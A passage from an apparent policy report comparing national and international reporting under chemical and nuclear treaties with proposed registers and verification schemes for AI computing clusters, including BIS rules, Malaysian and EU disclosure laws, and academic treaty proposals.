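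Two-layer reporting works rather well for explaining mismatches, because the national authorities hold the relevant company data and have the legal power to get more. But both authorities have to make the effort. A gap of 24.8 tonnes is smaller than the 30 tonnes that trigger a Schedule 3 declaration, so the OPCW and the two governments may well decide that it isn't worth the time.

Mismatches are common. In 2025, the OPCW notified 44 states of them through SIX, and each notice could cover one or more mismatches. Officials from 16 countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, met in Madrid in October 2024 to compare ways of resolving mismatches, according to the OPCW (2025). Their attendance shows that even well-staffed authorities have the problem.

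Frequent harmless mismatches make the check less useful for catching a diversion. If dozens of countries have discrepancies every year, and nearly all of the discrepancies come from dates, limits and customs codes, a real diversion looks like another clerical problem. The comparison also misses any shipment that both countries leave out.

### From The Hague to the factory gate

Inspectors can test a figure at its source. The OPCW (2025) carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024:

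| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 8 |

There are several thousand sites that the OPCW could inspect, so most of them go years without a visit.

An inspection follows the same route as a declaration, in the opposite direction. For the American plant that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, it would run roughly like this:

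1. The OPCW tells the US government which site it has chosen, at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach it. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, the minimum is 120 hours.
2. The government tells the owner, normally within six hours, and asks for consent. If the owner refuses, the government has to get a warrant.
3. An American host team, with a Commerce official in charge, meets the inspectors where they enter the country and travels with them to the plant.
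4. The plant's staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and its layout.
5. The inspectors tour the plant and compare its records with the declaration. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical site.
6. The inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the host team. Their final report goes to the US government, which can attach comments.

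If the OPCW gives the minimum notice and the government uses all six hours, the owner of the thiodiglycol plant has 42 hours to prepare, and the owner of a Schedule 3 plant has nearly five days. Forty-two hours is too little time to dismantle a production line or invent a year of consistent records, but enough to move a few drums to another building.

The host team must give inspectors the access they are entitled to under the treaty while protecting the company's secrets, and these duties can conflict. The team also comes from the government whose declaration the inspectors are testing. Its officials know the plant's paperwork and can clear up misunderstandings on the spot, which helps an honest government, but their presence also gives a dishonest government a chance to manage what the inspectors see.

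The Convention lets members request a challenge inspection of a site that another state hasn't declared, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. This is the OPCW's strongest tool against a false declaration, but no member asked for one in 2024, and none is known to have asked since the treaty took effect. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of being wrong.

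The IAEA can give less notice. It must usually give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice at most other facilities. It may carry out some routine inspections without warning. Under an Additional Protocol, it can ask for access to other buildings with a day's notice, or two hours' notice if its inspectors are already at the site. The state may send escorts, as long as they don't delay the inspectors.

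Some plants also use a "mailbox", which Cooley and Moran describe as a system that time-stamps and locks the data an operator enters. The operator might record each day which cylinders have arrived and what they contain. When inspectors arrive at short notice, they compare the cylinders with the entries. The operator can't adjust the entries to fit the visit, and has to report truthfully every day because inspectors could come on any day.

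A state can also obstruct inspections without openly refusing them. In 2019, about a tenth of states caused the IAEA problems over visas for inspectors, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the agency's choice of inspectors. Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities. Their authorities had said those areas held no nuclear material, and the inspectors wanted to confirm this. By the end of the year, one of these disputes had been resolved and the others were close to being resolved.

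### How the IAEA checks the national system

The IAEA uses a state's own accounting system but has to reach its own conclusions. One way to do this without measuring every item is to sample at random. Suppose a store holds 100 drums of uranium oxide, and the operator has secretly replaced the contents of 10 with sand. An inspector who measures 20 drums chosen at random has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only one drum holds sand, the chance falls to 20 percent. The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a loss it wants to detect before choosing how many drums to measure.

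Sampling tests only the material a state has declared, so the IAEA looks for undeclared material by studying the country as a whole. According to Cooley and Moran, the agency combines the state's reports, other states' declarations about their trade with that state, and public information that the agency has validated. Analysts then work out the ways the country could get material for a weapon and how long each step would take. If a country could build centrifuges, for example, they may prioritize signs that it is making or importing uranium hexafluoride.

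Other states' reports are especially valuable for checking a government's declaration because that government does not control them. If a neighbour reports selling it specialised equipment that the government did not declare, the IAEA can ask about that equipment specifically.

It is much harder to confirm that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits and other field checks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything else. It drew no conclusion for 15 states that still had the old small quantities protocol.

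A weak national authority slows all of this. In 2019 the IAEA found that authorities in 20 states with at least one nuclear facility had only a limited ability to check what operators told them, so they forward the operators' figures with little checking of their own. At 21 material balance areas, the balances were off by more than ordinary error could explain, and the IAEA saw signs of biased instruments, poor measurements or bad bookkeeping. It found no sign that anyone had diverted material, but poor measurement at a plant makes theft harder to detect.

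The causes were often basic. Some states had no safeguards authority, and in others the authority lacked staff, legal powers or independence from the operators it was supposed to supervise. In about a quarter of states, national law didn't cover everything that safeguards require.

States that want help with their nuclear accounting systems can ask the IAEA for a review, a service it has offered since 2004 (IAEA 2021). Preparations take six to nine months. A team of IAEA staff and outside experts then spends three to seven working days in the country reviewing its laws, accounts, trade controls, inspections and staffing, and may visit plants. Afterwards the government gets a report with recommendations, which it can turn into an action plan.

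The review is voluntary and isn't an inspection, which probably makes officials more willing to admit problems. But a government with a poor system, or something to hide, can choose not to ask for one. The IAEA carried out 24 reviews in 23 countries in about 17 years. It has since added COMPASS, a longer programme of training and other help. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana began a new round of COMPASS in 2024.

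### A laboratory that didn't tell its government

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without reporting it. They produced about 0.2 grams, with an average enrichment of around 10 percent, far less than the many kilograms a bomb needs. It later emerged that researchers had also separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s.

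The government said it hadn't authorised the work or known about it. The laser experiments came to light through the Additional Protocol, which had taken effect in South Korea that February. Officials learned what the laboratory had done while collecting information on fuel-cycle research for the first declaration. The ordinary accounting reports hadn't revealed the experiments, because those reports depended on the laboratory to report the material it used.

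South Korea's national authority therefore helped only once it had a duty to ask about research. Before that, the government had refused IAEA requests to visit the laser laboratories, saying it didn't yet have to allow such visits. Accepting that officials had known nothing also required some trust, because the government funded the institute. The IAEA's board called the failures a matter of serious concern but didn't refer the country to the UN Security Council.

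### A mistake in Tokyo

In June 2014 the Japanese press reported that the government had left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of two annual reports. This was enough for 80 bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms per weapon.

The plutonium was in fresh fuel at the Genkai nuclear plant. The operator had loaded the fuel into a reactor in March 2011, during a maintenance shutdown. The reactor stayed off after the Fukushima accident, and the operator removed the fuel two years later, still unused. Japan's reports listed only unused plutonium outside reactors, and officials had treated the fuel as in use because it was inside one.

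Japan omitted the 640 kilograms from the figures on civilian plutonium holdings that it and eight other countries voluntarily publish each year. It sends the IAEA separate, detailed accounts under its safeguards agreement, and these follow fuel into and out of a reactor. So the inspectors had not lost track of the plutonium, although some of the coverage gave that impression.

Independent analysts spotted the gap in the published figures. Japan's government caused the error, since the operator knew where its fuel was. The error was fairly easy to find and correct because the figures were public and a more detailed record existed elsewhere. A similar mistake in a confidential national total for a chemical would be harder to find and correct, because outsiders could not see the total and there would be no more detailed record to check it against.

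### Missing drums in Libya

A government can also report material correctly and then lose control of it. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors visited a site in Libya and found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing. The internationally recognised government had declared the drums but didn't control the area. The IAEA had postponed an earlier visit for security reasons. Soon after the IAEA announced the loss, forces in eastern Libya said they had found the drums a few kilometres away.

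The national authority could do little to guard the uranium or to investigate, but the inspectors knew from its declaration how many drums there should have been. Without it, they would have had no reason to think that any were missing.

### Governments that lied

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections, which regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. In the 1980s it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. The programme began under Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, which was hiding nuclear activities it was supposed to report to the IAEA.

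Inspectors found Iraq's undeclared machines for separating uranium, which used large magnets, only after the country's defeat in 1991. The UN Security Council had given them far wider access than a safeguards agreement does, and other governments had given them intelligence, including satellite images. The IAEA's 1992 decision to affirm its right to check for undeclared material and the Additional Protocol were both largely responses to Iraq.

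In 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly identified two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The IAEA later found that Iran had imported and processed uranium without reporting it. According to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had still given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that these places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Part of the evidence came from swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium, which can remain long after equipment has been removed.

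Iran's counterpart to the IAEA is its Atomic Energy Organization, which also runs the enrichment plants, so no independent office could question the operator's figures before they reach the IAEA.

Iran's case also shows that when a state stops reporting, an international inspectorate can describe the gap and complain about it but can't fill in the figures itself. After military attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran let inspectors back into most of the undamaged ones. But in November the IAEA (2025) was still waiting for the required report on the damaged facilities and the material in them. The United States, in its *U.S. Statement* (2025), told the agency's board that reports on Iran's uranium stockpiles had been missing for more than five months.

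The best-documented false chemical declaration is Syria's. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid threatened Western airstrikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared a weapons programme, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals removed from the country and of all 27 declared production facilities.

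Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. From 2014 a special OPCW team went through it with the Syrian authorities and raised 26 issues, many of which concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. By May 2026 the team had resolved seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

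For most of this time, Syria's national authority received the OPCW's questions and sent back answers that didn't resolve them. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended several of its rights. The suspension did not visibly change Syria's declaration.

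After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the OPCW dozens of boxes of documents, let it interview former weapons experts and took its teams to suspected sites. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 of these sites and thought that at least four might have to be declared. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, a team also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared sites.

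Syria's national authority went from hindering the OPCW to helping it, without any change in the reporting rules. The new government lacks the equipment and trained people it needs to search and secure the sites. After it reported 75 undeclared cylinders to the OPCW, they disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. In July 2026 the OPCW's council adopted a decision on restoring Syria's rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

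### Which failures two layers can catch

A national authority is well placed to catch a company or laboratory that hasn't reported, because it can search other records and compel an answer. The South Korean case suggests that it will do so mainly when the treaty requires it to ask about the relevant activity. An international body that asked laboratories directly would have had the same trouble finding them and less power to make them reply.

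The international body is better at catching a government's mistakes, provided it can compare the government's figures with something else, such as a partner country's trade figures, a second set of accounts, or a list of drums that inspectors can count. A production total for a Schedule 3 chemical has no such counterpart, so an error in it could last for years.

Neither layer reliably catches a government determined to lie. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, the important evidence came from intelligence, exiles, samples, a lost war or a new government. Direct reporting wouldn't have solved this problem, since state organisations ran the secret programmes and would have sent the same false figures to the IAEA or the OPCW themselves. The declarations still had some value, because once Syria had declared 26 locations, each additional one that inspectors confirmed was evidence of a violation.

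Direct reporting would help most where an honest operator files correct figures and its government then changes them. Of these cases, Japan's comes closest, and it was a mistake. That doesn't prove deliberate changes are rare, because a company normally doesn't see what its government sends abroad, and the inspectors don't see what the company filed. If the operator also sent a locked copy of its figures to the international body at the same time, as the IAEA's mailboxes allow for some plants, either side could discover a change, and the national authority would keep its role.

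## Who collects data on AI computing clusters now, and who would under proposed agreements

No international body receives declarations about AI computing clusters. Some governments collect part of the data, or plan to, mostly to enforce export controls or manage electricity use. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would require more reporting, but the proposals differ on whether a company should report to its own government, to an international body or to both.

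### What a compute register would record

A cluster is a large group of AI chips with a network fast enough for them to work together on one task, such as training a model. A compute register would probably need six facts about each one:

- **Chips:** their type and number, and perhaps serial numbers, so that an inspector can check whether a particular chip is still there.
- **Location:** the address of each building.
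- **Operator:** the company that runs the cluster, and the owners of the chips and the building if these are different companies.
- **Power:** how much electricity the site can draw and how much it uses.
- **Network:** the speed of the links between machines, since chips with slow links are much less useful for training a large model.
- **Main users:** the companies that rent much of the computing power.

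Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre and supplies the power and cooling. A Singaporean cloud company rents space in it for 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a unit of computing power. A Chinese company rents 1,000 of those chips over the internet. The Malaysian company knows how much electricity the building uses but may never have heard of the Chinese customer, so a register based only on the Malaysian company's reports could omit that customer.

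None of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed covers all six facts:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of September 2024 | US companies with very large clusters or training runs | BIS | Apparently never finalised |
| BIS remote access rule | Companies that ship or receive advanced chips in some countries | BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
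| Malaysian disclosure law | Data centre operators | Malaysian government | Planned, with a bill expected in 2027 |
| EU data centre database | Data centre operators | European database, in some countries through the national government | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of large models | European Commission | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | New York State | Main provisions start on 1 January 2027 |

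### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The work went to BIS, which also collects the American chemical declarations.

In January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as possible developers of large models. That September it proposed regular reporting, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

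- train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication);
- acquire or develop a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so the limit for clusters was equivalent to roughly 100,000 of these chips. At top speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of top speed it would take about a month.

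BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time. It expected the reporting to take all of them together about 5,000 hours a year. The procedure was as follows:

1. Every quarter, the company emailed BIS a notice of the activities it planned for the next six months. The dates were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.
2. BIS sent the company questions, which it had to answer within 30 days.
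3. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it. It had seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. Once the company had nothing more to report, it had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

With so few declarants, BIS could write questions for each company instead of designing one form for thousands of plants. The quarterly notices would also have given it much more recent information than an annual declaration does.

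As a compute register, though, the draft had gaps. Most of the topics BIS had to ask about concerned models: how companies trained them, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what safety tests had found. The list didn't include a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was only a minimum.

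A company could also have stayed below the cluster limit by splitting its chips. Two halls with 60,000 H100s each would have counted as separate clusters if the link between them was slow enough, and neither would have reached 10²⁰ operations per second. But the company would still have had to report any large enough training run that used both halls.

The duty applied to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, so it depended more on a company's legal nationality than on where its chips were. An American company could have had to report a cluster in another country to the US government, while the rule would have given that country's government no information.

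BIS would have kept the data to itself. The Defense Production Act, the law on military supply that BIS relied on, prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although its draft had companies email their first notices.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to demand this information from companies, and with it the main federal plan for regularly counting large clusters in the United States. It didn't by itself remove the power to demand the information, which came from the Defense Production Act.

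### Export controls

The US government has shown more interest in American chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes two ways to raise the limit. A provider could meet strict security and reporting standards, or the country's government could reach an understanding with Washington.

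The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, formally rescinds and replaces the Diffusion Rule. It targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also needs one if a customer's ultimate parent company is based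 there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that puts that threshold at about 750 H100s.

The limit is therefore more than 100 times lower than the one in the 2024 proposal, though it counts only the computing power that goes to these customers. In the Malaysian example, the Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s, or about 16 million TPP, so the rule applies. If it rented 700, the total would be 11.2 million TPP, which is under the limit.

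Splitting chips between buildings is also less useful for avoiding the limit than under the 2024 proposal, because the limit applies across "linked data centers", including distant sites connected digitally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

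The rule uses chip suppliers to obtain information about users. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to provide the information.

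Most of these records seem to stay in the suppliers' files unless BIS asks for them or a company applies for a licence. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. These applications could give BIS its first detailed view of many of these arrangements.

BIS also gets some monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if certain reporting conditions are met.

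Law firms disagree about who has to file the reports. Katten says the American company that receives the chips must file, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter or whoever else transfers them. The answer affects how useful the reports are, because an exporter may know only what it shipped, while a recipient should know what it has installed.

The rule also ended another source of data. It removes the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That programme let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted reporting duties and on-site reviews.

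Because this is an export rule, it provides little information about clusters inside the United States. It also doesn't cover Chinese clusters built from domestic chips. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centres' operations and chip use, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released its rule. Of the 117 data centre projects Malaysia had approved, 55 were already operating.

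Operators would have to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) they import. The minister also wants to know where each data centre is and which companies are behind it. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad.

The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes him as saying that if American officials wanted confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". The operator would report to the Malaysian government, which would answer questions from the US government. This resembles two-layer reporting, except that the second recipient is another government and gets the data only when it asks.

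The law will require operators to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, the minister says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia would therefore have a record of the 20,000 H100s in the example, but not of uncontrolled chips in a neighbouring hall.

The government doesn't yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that operators hadn't previously had to disclose them and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Companies that only rent out space may also know little about who uses the chips. Tan thought the first priority should be a secure reporting channel that doesn't expose commercial secrets.

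The declarations could be difficult to check. A site that declares 5,000 GPUs but uses enough electricity for 20,000 would look suspicious, but smaller differences are hard to interpret because cooling, idle chips and other equipment all affect the total. Tom's Hardware, a technology website, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. The minister didn't say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

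American pressure gives Malaysia a reason to collect the data. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. But the threat could also discourage a government from reporting violations it finds, since Washington might treat them as evidence of poor enforcement.

### Energy and model reporting in the European Union

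The EU has a database of data centres, which it set up to track energy efficiency. A data centre has to report if its computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a data centre containing only these servers would reach the reporting threshold at roughly 400 chips.

The operator reports the data centre's location, size, power capacity, and electricity and water use every year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. A member state can collect the figures through a national scheme and pass them to the European database. Without a national scheme, operators send them to the database directly. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

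Operators already send this database three of the six facts a compute register would need: the location, the operator and the power. But they don't have to list AI chips or name the customers who rent them, so a bank's server hall would be hard to tell from an AI cluster that uses the same amount of power.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers instead report directly to the European Commission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model reaches, or is going to reach, 10²⁵ training operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the BIS proposal. The duty also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

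The Commission receives these notices directly from companies, as it does nuclear accounts under Euratom. But the notices concern models. They can show that a company has used a great deal of computing power, but they don't list the clusters it used.

### American states and China

American state laws also focus on developers. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to register with the state, but it doesn't appear to cover a landlord or cloud company that only rents out computing power. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

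An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers before renting them enough computing power to train a very large model, but the customer records would have stayed mainly with the operators. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In China, companies file certain algorithms and public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration. The public lists of these filings don't show which clusters the algorithms and services run on. Officials who plan the country's computing infrastructure probably have figures on its data centres, but a foreign government can't get them from these lists.

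### Krawec's hardware inventory reports

The international proposal closest to a direct compute register comes from a comparison with nuclear inspections. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. Krawec then assessed whether each equivalent was technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon it could be introduced.

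Her "hardware inventory report" is the equivalent of the physical inventory listing, a nuclear plant's list of every batch in stock. An AI developer or data centre operator would list all the hardware at a site, including chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and send the list confidentially to a central international organisation.

Krawec rates the feasibility of these reports as "low" because they require an international body that can compel companies to report, and none exists. This obstacle arises partly because AI companies would report directly to that body, whereas nuclear operators report to a national or regional authority. Krawec doesn't assess a version in which AI companies report to their own governments first. That version would still need an international body to receive the reports, but the body wouldn't need power over companies.

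Two of her other tools don't require a treaty. She gives a "high" rating to a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's system automatically collects news, scientific papers, government publications and social media posts. It adds new material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. An AI version could include research papers, company announcements and shipping records for computing hardware.

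Independent researchers could build such a database without permission from governments or companies, which makes it the quickest of Krawec's proposals. It would be incomplete, because it would depend on what people publish, but it could give inspectors a list of suspected sites to compare with official declarations. Krawec also suggests studying whether thermal images could help estimate a data centre's energy use.

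The other tool is voluntary reporting, which she rates "medium". Developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of how much computing power they used. A company that wanted to hide a large training run would leave it out, so these summaries would be more useful for building habits of disclosure than for catching violations.

### Belfield's national rules and international agency

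In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that companies tell their national government about large data centres, large training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. An International AI Agency would then monitor the national systems and help make them consistent with one another.

Belfield expects the national rules to become stricter over time. Auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymous reports on how heavily the chips are used. In one method he describes, the auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

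Regulators could later visit data centres, check that nobody has tampered with the chips, and compare their findings with the usage reports. The international agency would begin by testing advanced models and agreeing on safeguards. It would then monitor compliance and eventually try out its own audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield adds a "Secure Chips Agreement" to give countries a reason to take part. Under it, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that chips were still with their recorded owners.

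The registry would provide a separate record to compare with companies' declarations. If it showed that the Singaporean cloud company had bought 20,000 chips but the company had declared only 15,000, the authorities would know to look for the other 5,000 and would have serial numbers to help find them.

His case for the plan depends on how few companies are involved. He thinks regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, and that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

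Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if developers could train advanced models with far less computing power, or spread training over many smaller sites. He also thinks building these institutions may take years or decades.

In September 2024 Belfield described reporting of large American data centres as an existing requirement that governments could build on. The executive order behind that requirement has since been revoked, so the United States would need a new rule before it had national declarations for an international agency to monitor.

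### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies. Each government would regulate the AI companies in its territory, and the organisation would check whether that government's laws and enforcement met international standards.

Other countries would enforce certification. They could refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export advanced chips to it. The model resembles international aviation, where an agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

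Under this arrangement, a company's data could stay with its national regulator. The international organisation would need enough information to judge the regulator, such as a sample of its inspection files, but not necessarily a list of every cluster. This protects companies' secrets better than a central register would, but it makes it harder to notice a cluster that the regulator has overlooked or is hiding.

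### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of AI that greatly surpasses humans. In 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs.

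The draft covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, or about two servers. Each government would find the clusters in its territory, have the owners move them to monitored sites, and declare them to an international technical body. That body would check how the owners used the chips.

The limit is so low because the draft also prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At top speed, 16 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a cluster at the limit in the 2024 BIS proposal could perform them in less than three hours.

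The low limit would make the register far more complete but much harder to compile. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. Under the MIRI draft, governments would also have to find universities, hospitals and small businesses with a few racks of chips. Many of these organizations would not know that an arms control treaty applied to them.

### Evidence from the chips

Two studies from July 2025 deal mainly with how to check declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods for overseeing the use of thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

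*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares several possible agreements. It examines how states could check one another's compliance without revealing secrets, when a rich and determined government might try to cheat.

Neither study depends on a particular reporting chain. A monitoring device could send its results to the national authority, to an international body or to both at once. Such devices would help confirm what happens at declared clusters, but nobody can attach one to a cluster they don't know about. Whistleblowers, intelligence and chip sales records would be more useful for finding undeclared clusters.

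The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | First recipient | Second recipient | Data passed on | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krawec's hardware inventory reports | International body | None | Not applicable, since the body receives the full hardware list directly | Public information, voluntary disclosures, inspections or monitoring |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Company's government | International AI Agency | Evidence that national rules work; the amount of site data is open | Usage reports, audits, chip registry |
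| Trager and colleagues' certification | Company's government | International certifying organisation | Evidence about laws and enforcement, not necessarily site data | Audits of governments; trade limits for uncertified countries |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Company's government | International technical body | Details of each covered cluster | Monitored sites, chip tracking, checks on chip use |
| Baker and colleagues' verification methods | Open | Open | Evidence of how chips are used | Chip security features, attached devices, whistleblowers |
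| Oxford's verification study | Open | Other states or a shared body | Depends on the agreement | Methods meant to work even if a government tries to cheat |

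## Should compute registers use two layers?

Belfield would have AI companies report to their own governments first, while Krawec would have hardware inventory reports go straight to an international body. The chemical and nuclear systems can help in choosing between these designs only to the extent that a national authority would do similar work for AI chips. Some of that work would be easier, because few companies make the chips and an inspector can count them, but some would be harder, mainly because a customer can use a cluster in another country without moving anything across a border.

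### Finding operators and making them report

An authority that wanted to find large AI clusters could start with the chip makers' sales records, whereas a chemical authority has to look among refineries and cosmetics firms for companies that must file declarations.

Even outsiders can identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch tied only about 3 million (15 percent) to particular buildings, but it looked only for large sites. A government could close much of this gap by ordering the known owners to say where their chips are.

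The other 4.5 million chips are a harder problem. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of them to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the size limit in an agreement falls, finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly predicts that inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters, but that violators might have small secret ones.

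A register of clusters with more than 10,000 chips should therefore be easier to complete than a list of chemical plants. A register with a threshold of 16 chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would probably be harder.

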